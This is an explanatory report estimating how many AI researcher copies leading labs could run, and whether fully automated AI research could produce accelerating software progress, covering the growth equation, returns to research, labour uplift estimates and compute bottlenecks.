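| Assumption | Generous value | Harsh value | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips that run researchers | 100% | 6% | 17-fold |
| Share of peak speed that becomes output | 20% | 1% | 20-fold |
| Tokens per second to match a person | 10 | 100 | 10-fold |
| Share of attempts that produce usable work | 100% | 50% | 2-fold |
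| Human-speed workers on a million chips | 100 million | 15,000 | 6,700-fold |

At ten times human speed, the 15,000 workers become 1,500 copies.

The estimates range from 15,000 to 100 million, so a single headline number is of little use. But even 15,000 would be a large research staff. Working all 168 hours of the week, they would do as much as 63,000 people with forty-hour weeks. Denain and colleagues put total employment at the leading AI companies at around 10,000, and many of those employees are not researchers.

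The largest companies also have more than a million chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 at more than 10%. Companies also choose the 6%, and one that prioritized research over customers could multiply its fleet several times over in an afternoon, at least until the researchers ran short of experiments to do.

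So a company will probably have enough chips to run more AI researchers than it has human ones. But the formula doesn't show whether each copy does the work of a human researcher.

### Fewer copies or faster ones

The formula implies that a company can always double the speed of its copies by running half as many. On real chips, doubling the speed leaves fewer than half as many copies, because fewer of them can share each read of the model's weights from memory.

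Dean calculates both extremes for a thousand of the chips he expects a leading company to design for itself by 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second from it. The model has ten trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes.

To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip and fills the spare memory with caches. The model and 1.8 terabytes reserved for other purposes leave 11 terabytes per chip, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. The thousand chips then run 440,000 copies. But every step now requires fetching 16 terabytes of parameters and caches. Each chip fetches 720 terabytes a second, so it can take only 45 steps a second, and each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

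To run copies as fast as possible, the company spreads one model over ten chips and has it serve only ten copies. The ten chips together fetch 7,200 terabytes a second, and each step needs only 5.3 terabytes, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second. At this speed, the thousand chips run only 1,000 copies.

Making the copies 30 times faster reduces their number by more than 99%, and total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Dean expects a company to choose a middle option, with around 300,000 copies averaging 20 times human thinking speed.

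Aschenbrenner uses a gentler rule, which he takes from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt: a company can swap k^3 parallel copies for one copy that is k^2 times as fast. With k = 5, it gives up 125 copies for one that runs 25 times as fast, and loses four-fifths of the total work. Aschenbrenner concludes that his fleet could become a million copies at 100 times human speed, up from about 5 times. But that fleet would do the work of 100 million human researchers, the same total he started with, so his figure leaves out the loss. At 5 times human speed, 100 million researcher-equivalents are only 20 million copies, which the company could swap under the rule for roughly 220,000 at 100 times human speed. That is still a very large fleet, but it is less than a quarter of the published figure.

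Running fewer copies at higher speed may be worth the penalty when each step of a project depends on the last, because extra copies don't help there. Extra copies are also less useful if they think alike, as the nine copies of Claude tended to do.

### Why one copy can only go so fast

A model can't write the next token until it has the previous one. Each step takes a minimum time however many chips share the work, because signals have to travel between chips and software has to schedule the calculation. Test runs in Epoch AI's analysis imply an overhead of about 5 milliseconds per step, which limits each copy of the model to about 200 steps a second.

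Engineers can get more than one token out of a step. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the predictions at once. Epoch AI says the best versions triple the speed, which would raise the cap to about 600 tokens a second. Reaching Dean's figure of 1,350 tokens a second would also require lower overheads, and he says it assumes connections between chips fast enough not to slow anything down.

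Different hardware could raise the limit. Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, keeps its memory next to its processors and can fetch 21,000 terabytes of data a second, thousands of times as much as an H100. But it holds only 44 gigabytes. By Dean's figures, each chip costs $2–3 million, and it would take twelve to store Kimi K2.6, before adding any caches.

Current models are well below these limits. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that leading models wrote about 30 to 60 tokens a second, which is about four to seven times human speed if a person thinks at 8 tokens a second. But if GPT-5 needs between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, a copy running at 45 tokens a second would take between 37 minutes and six hours to do it.

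Other evidence is more favorable to the models. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* used METR's data from early 2025 and found that AI systems were on average roughly five times as fast as people, and perhaps five to ten times cheaper. Those systems probably wrote less before acting than GPT-5 does, and the tasks had clear endpoints.

To match the superhuman coder's speed, a copy must do an hour's work in two minutes. If that work takes 100,000 tokens, the copy must write more than 800 tokens a second, and if it takes a million, more than 8,000, which is far beyond anything Dean projects. Faster chips alone are unlikely to be enough. The models would also have to use fewer tokens per task or split each task among several copies. AI companies have an incentive to reduce token use anyway, because it cuts the cost of serving customers.

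Even a copy that thinks instantly has to wait for its tools. Amodei includes this limit in his definition, noting that the copies may have to wait for the physical world or for the software they use. Karpathy's agent used five-minute training runs on one chip, so it could complete at most 12 experiments an hour, however fast it thought.

### What other estimates find

Denain and colleagues made the best-documented published estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models can already do. They estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways. The first used OpenAI's chips for running models, which were equal to about 480,000 H100s and could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used the number of messages ChatGPT was sending, around 4 billion a day, which suggested about 20 trillion tokens. Their median estimate was 19 trillion.

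Dividing that by the 240,000 tokens a person thinks in an eight-hour day gives 80 million workers. Dividing it by the tokens GPT-5 needs for a day of METR's tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The median does not support the "tens of millions" in the article's abstract.

They also tried the older approach of comparing chips with the brain. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, the same chips amount to only about 100,000 workers. But no one knows how many operations a brain really does, and models don't use their operations the way a brain does.

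The 7 million workers in this estimate each work eight hours a day. If they worked around the clock, as Aschenbrenner's do, there would be 2.3 million, or about five per H100. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, calculated from prices that an H100 does about an hour of expert work in half an hour, which makes two workers per chip, again only on tasks that models can already do. The generous example had 100 workers per chip, and the harsh one had a quarter of a worker for each chip that runs researchers. Two to five per chip is a sensible middle estimate for 2025 models, though it is probably too high for long projects, where contexts grow and attempts fail more often.

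The 2026 estimate of digital employees is just 6.8 million worldwide. One of its three methods divides the industry's annual revenue of about $90 billion by what a full-time AI worker would cost, so it reflects what customers are paying for more than what the chips could do.

Any such count goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4-fold yearly growth is for a model of fixed size and contexts of fixed length. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of AI "cognitive labour" at more than twentyfold a year, because it also counts improvements in the models. If both are right, those improvements account for a factor of about six. That factor is harder to measure, since it depends on deciding how many of last year's AI workers one of this year's equals.

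### Fleets that already run

Actual fleets are easier to count in agents or dollars than in researchers. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this figure totals agents' running time and does not measure how much human work they replace. Tunguz, an investor who summarised OpenAI's figures, writes that a top researcher there now directs four agents in parallel.

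Use is very uneven. According to Fortune, the median researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day in computing, while those of a researcher at the 90th percentile cost over $7,000. Dividing the median bill by 3.1 workdays, or about 25 hours, gives $24 per hour of agent time. The true average must be higher, because a few heavy users pull the average bill well above the median. Denain and colleagues had estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of human debugging for $1 to $10. An hour of agent time isn't the same as an hour of human work, but the gap is a reason not to estimate a fleet's cost from the price of short, tidy tasks.

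Token counts can be a badly misleading measure of added labor. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million tokens of output per employee per day. By the thinking-speed yardstick, that equals four extra workers per employee, but Meta plainly did not gain the labor of 340,000 more people. By the METR yardstick, it equals at most about one extra worker per employee, and perhaps an eighth of one. Even this lower estimate assumes that people used all of the output.

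Any count of agents has the same problem, because an agent that is waiting for a training run, repeating another agent's work or heading down a dead end still counts as one. AI 2027 allows for some of this when it counts four copies as one top coder. Anthropic's roughly 30,000 internal agents would match the number in the definition of a superhuman coder for a company with 1,000 researchers, but the definition also sets conditions for speed and skill, which a head count doesn't measure.

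Skill is the hardest to quantify. Ten thousand copies of a model that can each do 80% of a researcher's job don't add up to 8,000 researchers, because they all fail at the same 20%. People on a human team have different strengths, so they can cover each other's gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition accounts for this by requiring enough variety of expertise to match both the best person and other top people with complementary skills.

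The fleet's relative size also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, credits current progress to between thousands and tens of thousands of researchers. The harsh example's 15,000 workers would roughly match that workforce. Davidson's comparison in Transformer was with fewer than a hundred top researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that automated researchers would soon outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude. Even the harsh example supports that claim when the human group is this small, provided each copy is as good as the people it is counted against.

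A more recent definition doesn't specify a number of copies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the superhuman AI researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human team with no AI. A few thousand copies that chose their own experiments might meet this definition, even if 100 million that still needed people to choose them could fall short.

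## How more research labour could speed up AI progress

A fleet of AI researchers adds labour, but ten times the labour doesn't bring ten times the progress, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. But a fleet that improves AI software also improves itself. Economists model these effects with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe human inventors.

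### The growth equation

Forethought, a research organisation, uses a toy example to show how more research labour could speed up AI progress. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finishes in a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster still. If it takes six papers, the pair needs three months, and each later doubling is slower. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime.

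The equation says the same thing for any numbers:

g = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of AI software, measured so that doubling it is worth as much as running twice as many copies on the same chips. g is its growth rate, R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) reflects crowding. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. With λ = 0.6, they make it improve only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, doubling the software level halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

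While humans do the research, R doesn't depend on A. A fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress, so a field needs a growing workforce to keep its pace. Growth stays steady if R^λ and A^β rise at the same rate, so each doubling of R supports λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is r, the *returns to software research*. If research effort doubles every 12 months and software doubles every 10, r is 1.2. In a field that grows steadily, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort, so either can be used to estimate r.

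If AI does all the research, R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1.

With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. With λ = 0.8, each takes about 15% longer. If the first doubling takes six months, the two cases soon look very different:

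| Doubling | λ = 1.2, so r = 1.2 | λ = 0.8, so r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten together | 2.9 years | 10.1 years |

The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. A λ of 1.2 is hard to take literally, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 also give an r of 1.2, but then each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last.

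The accelerating case can't continue forever. Its doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many would fit into 46 months, after which the software would be infinitely good. But a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so there is a best one, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches it. The acceleration could end long before that, or it could bring enormous improvements first.

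The equation also leaves out data, months-long training runs and the compute needed for experiments, and it assumes that AI can do every research task. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds compute by treating research effort as a combination of labour and compute.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe another problem with treating software as a single number. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that step's compute by 90% reduces the total by 45%, but cutting it to zero would reduce the total by only 50%. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in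 designing new kinds of model.

### Forethought's estimate of r

In Forethought's 2025 analysis, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether r is above 1 for AI software. If it is, AI that does all the research could keep speeding up its own progress without new chips. They call this a *software intelligence explosion*.

Their best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI found that between 2012 and 2022 the compute needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of people publishing on the subject and got a central estimate of 1.4 for r, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of these fields have little in common with today's language models.

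Eth and Davidson then raised the estimate of r, because training efficiency is only part of software progress. Developers also improve models after training, with fine-tuning and better prompts, which might double r. Better software also makes models more capable as well as cheaper, which might double it again. Their best guess was that r is roughly 1 to 4, and they concluded that the feedback loop is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, though they wrote that their case was far from a proof.

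As an illustration, they assumed that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With r = 3 and no crowding, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and about 8 days. With r = 0.7, those doublings take 41, 55 and 74 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They estimate very roughly that AI now improves about as much in a year from software and hardware together. So even a feedback loop that gradually slows could bring a year of fast progress, starting from systems that already match human researchers.

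The main weakness of the estimate is that the historical progress happened while researchers were also getting many more chips. If the extra chips caused some of that progress, r for labour alone is lower. Counting authors is also a crude way to measure research effort, since it gives a student's first paper the same weight as a breakthrough.

A later paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), gives a slightly narrower range for r. It uses work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Davidson is one of the paper's many authors, so it is not a fully independent check on Forethought's estimate.

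Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough estimate of r for the AI companies themselves. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If the laboratories' own chips have grown at that rate, and a third of research spending goes on staff and the rest on chips, total research effort roughly triples every year. Estimates of the yearly improvement in software range from threefold to tenfold, which gives an r between 1.0 and 2.1 for labour and chips together. More labour alone would achieve less if the number of chips stayed fixed.

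### How fast and how far the loop could go

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned the equation into a simulation. They imagined AI that replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and they held the company's chips constant from then on. Their estimate of r begins with the image recognition figure and adjusts it five times:

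| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Image recognition data | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger clusters to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%. Several of these adjustments are judgement calls large enough to determine whether it does. For example, without the doubling for more capable models, the same steps give about 0.6, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

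They also estimated how much faster progress becomes on the first day. In their model, labour and experiment compute matter equally, and λ is 0.6. Thirty times as many copies then make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while thirty times the thinking speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined factor of 15. Extra speed helps more than extra copies because it causes no crowding, so a company has reason to accept fewer copies if they run faster. Surveys of researchers and other methods mostly gave factors between 5 and 28. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier, weaker systems will already have found the easy improvements.

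The last big input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first automated researcher takes about 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient. They add another four to ten factors of ten because AI could learn better than people do, by studying for longer, using better teaching material and sharing knowledge directly between copies. Overall, software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten.

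They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges and found about a 60% chance that the loop compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses ten. These are years of total progress at recent rates, from both software and chips. They assume software has supplied about half of that progress, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress.

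The feedback loop adds little in the middle of these ranges. With every input at its median, a software doubling takes 11 days at the start, compared with three months before automation. The pace rises by only about 16% over the next three months, as r falls towards 1, and then slows. By the end of the year, a doubling takes more than a month. The year brings 26 doublings, fewer than the 32 there would have been if the initial pace had held. Most of the acceleration in this middle case comes from the sudden arrival of a large, fast workforce. The feedback matters much more in the extreme cases, where r starts high and the limits are far away.

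Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say its most uncertain input is how far software is from its limits. That input depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be badly wrong, and on gains in training efficiency far larger than any on record. In a 2025 essay that Davidson and Houlden cite, Erdil and Barnett doubt that such a loop could produce more than one tenfold improvement in algorithms. The model also doesn't describe how AI would improve software, so it can't show whether the ideas needed for those improvements exist.

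Davidson and Houlden tested two objections to their estimate by modelling gradual AI improvement before full automation and, separately, retraining each new model from scratch. Neither changed the results much. Their estimate is too low in one respect, because a real company would keep adding chips. AI 2027 describes faster progress than their median, with roughly six years of progress in eight months, and Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance to something even faster.

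### Before AI does all the research

All these calculations start from the point where AI can do the whole job. Before then, better software raises research effort by less, because people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how much a model's capabilities rise with better algorithms, and by how much research effort rises with those capabilities. Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the product is above 1.

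Some researchers measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research 15% more productive for the loop of AI improving AI to sustain itself. They put the gain since coding agents arrived at about 9% per point, so in September 2026 they judged that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. The 9% figure relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and there are no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems that do research.

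### Cotra's calculation of labour uplift

Two months later METR reported that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated the labour uplift needed to produce that speed-up. She arrived at a figure of about 10 in three steps.

She first separates the contribution of algorithms from that of chips. She assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so compute multipliers must account for the whole acceleration. If they used to supply half of all progress, they must now grow three times as fast for the total to double, because the other half continues at its old rate. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must grow 2.5 times as fast. Because the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused are uncertain, she uses a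 range of 2 to 3 for this speedup.

Next she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding compute multipliers, and that experiment compute stayed on trend. Doubling labour then speeds up the search by a factor of only the square root of 2, so the labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic has been using up ideas faster than usual for months, so keeping the same pace now takes more labour than at the start. Cotra doesn't spell out this adjustment, but its size can be roughly estimated from the growth equation. Suppose compute multipliers used to grow threefold a year and have grown three times as fast for six months. Algorithms are then three times better than they would otherwise have been. With a β of 0.25, Davidson and Houlden's median, the uplift needed to keep that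 pace rises from 9 to about 16. At the low end of her range, it rises from 4 to about 5. Her estimate of "maybe" tenfold is near the middle of these two results.

The result looks inconsistent with the formula Kwa uses, in which an uplift of 3.5 is enough to double the pace. Most of the difference comes from Cotra's first step, where faster researchers speed up only the algorithmic part of progress. The formula Kwa uses applies the uplift to progress as a whole. Cotra's version seems more realistic for a company whose training compute isn't growing any faster.

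The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. The next table changes one assumption at a time from a baseline with a doubled pace, algorithms supplying half of earlier progress, and a labour weight of 0.5. It leaves out the last step, which would raise all the figures.

| Assumption changed | Growth in compute multipliers | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times as fast | 9 |
| Algorithms supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | 2.5 times | 6.3 |
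| AI raised the pace to 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 |
| AI raised the pace to 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| AI raised the pace to 3 times | 5 times | 25 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.6 | 3 times | 6.2 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.4 | 3 times | 16 |
| Experiment compute is double its trend | 3 times | 4.5 |

The 1.7 comes from Lifland and colleagues, who start from METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The last row reflects an objection from Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, so Anthropic's experiment compute has probably grown faster than usual. Tadepalli estimates that doubling it would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. With an AI-driven pace of 1.7 and doubled experiment compute, the required uplift falls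 to about 3, which would still be a large effect but well below tenfold.

A tenfold uplift is worth more than a tenfold larger staff, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people. Tadepalli uses this to argue against such high uplift estimates. He calculates that even with an uplift of 7, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he suspects that its staff would disagree. The 98% figure assumes strong crowding, where the value of a workforce grows only with the square root of its size, so that one researcher at seven times normal speed is worth 49 at normal speed.

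He also cites a survey at OpenAI in which researchers' answers to this kind of question imply an uplift of only 1.3. The survey used an older model, GPT-5.2, as its baseline, so the figure excludes whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Neither figure is precise enough to confirm or rule out her calculation. Because she infers the uplift from the pace of progress, her calculation isn't separate evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

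Even if uplift is high today, the loop may not keep accelerating after full automation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from METR's findings that more capable models add much more research labour than he had believed. He changed his mind only slightly about how far extra labour can make up for limited compute, and thinks the loop "could still go either way". He argues that Anthropic's acceleration may be evidence of a stronger loop even if AI didn't cause it. If the company doubled its pace without much extra labour, each unit of research effort must be yielding more progress than expected, which would also strengthen the loop, unless the company was hiring faster or running far more experiments.

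## What could limit the speed-up

In the calculations so far, extra labour always speeds up progress, though with diminishing returns. In Cotra's version, multiplying labour by nine triples the rate of finding compute multipliers, and multiplying it by a million would raise that rate a thousandfold. Sceptics expect a bottleneck long before that point. A laboratory could run short of human reviewers, chips for experiments, time for training runs or good data, or a million researchers might have no useful way to divide the work.

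### Work that only people can do

Amdahl's law gives the simplest limit. If AI can't speed up a fifth of the work, a ten-week project still takes at least two weeks, so the speed-up is at most fivefold. Human code review has been one such bottleneck at Anthropic.

The law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, but a laboratory can change the mix. It might stop asking a person to choose carefully among ten ideas and have AI try all ten. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a more general formula. If people still have to do a share s of research tasks and AI does everything else for almost nothing, research capacity can grow by at most

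maximum gain = (1/s)^(1/(1−σ))

σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. With σ = 0, no input can replace another and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, so a share of one fifth gives a maximum speed-up of 5. With σ = 0.5, the same share gives a maximum of 25.

The human share also shrinks as AI improves. If it falls from a fifth to a tenth, the maximum speed-up at σ = 0.5 rises from 25-fold to 100-fold. Human tasks therefore hold research back for long only if AI remains unable to do some of them. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottleneck from the remaining human tasks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard, or on how much those tasks would slow everything else.

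### Experiments need chips

The number of chips available for testing ideas could limit the speed-up, however many AI researchers a company has. Experiments already use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that never fed directly into a product.

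Economists describe the trade-off with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Set today's compute, labour and output all to 1. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula simplifies to 2 / (1/compute + 1/labour). Ten times the labour gives an output of 1.8. A million times the labour makes 1/labour vanish, but 1/compute is still there, so output never gets past 2. Any σ below 1 produces a ceiling of this kind, and its height depends heavily on the exact value:

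| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |

The last row is the square-root rule that Cotra uses. At ten times the labour, the rows still have fairly similar values, so METR's finding of no clear bottleneck at Anthropic so far is weak evidence about much larger fleets. But it may be evidence against the lowest elasticities. If Cotra is right that AI labour alone has nearly tripled the growth of compute multipliers at Anthropic, σ can't be as low as 0.5.

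Epoch AI argued that a software-only acceleration would peter out before efficiency had improved tenfold, assuming an elasticity of 0.7 taken from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a reply to Epoch, puts economists' estimates for other industries at roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speed-up at a factor of between 2 and 100.

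Forethought doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. In the settings they come from, the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. The figures also describe the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become faster and cleverer as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

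Estimates of elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms eventually redesign production around whatever has become plentiful. That takes people years, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

Forethought's other main argument is that the low ceilings on the speed-up are hard to believe. An elasticity (σ) of 0.7 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers working in today's laboratories could make software progress only about six times as fast. Forethought thinks they could do much better by designing better experiments, stopping hopeless ones early and optimising every piece of code. It finds any ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. These judgements are intuitions informed by conversations with researchers,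 and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. It estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute grows 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

### What the companies' own spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to measure the elasticity rather than use an existing estimate. They collected 27 company-years of data on wages, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

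The method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs that does the job. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. σ is 1 if a company doubles its compute per employee when that relative price halves, and 0 if it doesn't change the mix. The companies increased compute per employee enormously, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, labour can replace compute so easily that compute puts no ceiling on the speed-up.

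Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure, on the idea that researchers may need a certain number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models, rather than compute as such. Those models grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper, and its cost rose faster than wages. Yet companies kept spending a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that extra researchers couldn't replace large experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

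The same 27 data points support either no ceiling or the hardest possible one, depending on what counts as the input. They can't be used to settle which is right because they don't include yearly figures for research compute, the series that matters most. Whitfill and Wu instead set research compute at a third of training compute for every company in every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Once the analysis also controls for training compute, prices can only explain how many people each company employed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

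The one-third figure also looks odd beside the later estimate that OpenAI uses nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, though the two may define research differently. An error would do harm only if it grew over the years.

The optimistic estimate is uncertain too. Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 implies a ceiling on the speed-up, although with equal weights that ceiling would be more than 300-fold.

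Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They would like companies to randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets, and they suggest using AI labour in place of people because it is cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

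### Asking researchers

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each colleague was replaced by 30 digital copies, equally skilled and thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on separate chips.

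Most of the five named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that a queue of jobs was already waiting for chips, so extra thinking wouldn't bring an enormous speed-up. They still expected substantial gains, but of very different sizes:

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of experiments from running them smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
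| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5–3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 2–10 times | about 3 times | more than from fixing all bugs (1.5–2 times) |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly far more | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5–10 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | no estimate | 3–10 times | 15–20% |

With equal weights, the CES formula turns 900 times the labour into a speed-up of about 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 10 at 0.83 and 30 at 1. The five researchers' answers therefore cover most of the range that the economists disagree about. The researchers also disagree about whether the speed-up would grow or shrink over time. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to go ten times as fast, but the first ten years' worth to go only about three times as fast, because the easy gains would run out. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow.

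Much of the disagreement is about how wasteful research is now. Researcher 5 thought that bug-free experiments would save 5% of the time, while researchers 3 and 4 said they would work two to five times as fast. The larger figures make more sense if, as one interviewee suggested, a "bug" includes running a flawless experiment and then realising that it answered the wrong question.

The five interviewees are a tiny sample drawn from the interviewers' own networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. They also spoke before coding agents became part of everyday research. Compute also came up as a limit in 11 of the more recent interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some participants considered it an engineering problem that more building would solve, while others considered it a physical barrier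 to explosive growth. Two thought validation was the harder problem, because AI can produce any number of ideas but has to identify the few good ones.

### Getting more out of each chip

If choosing experiments is the weak point, better research taste would get more progress from a fixed supply of chips. *TasteVal* (2026) treats this as a second feedback loop, because more capable models choose better experiments as well as doing more thinking per chip. With the paper's figures for how fast taste improves, the share of simulations in the AI Futures Project's model in which better taste alone kept progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. The paper calls these results naive extrapolations, and they depend on assumptions about the parts of taste that it didn't measure.

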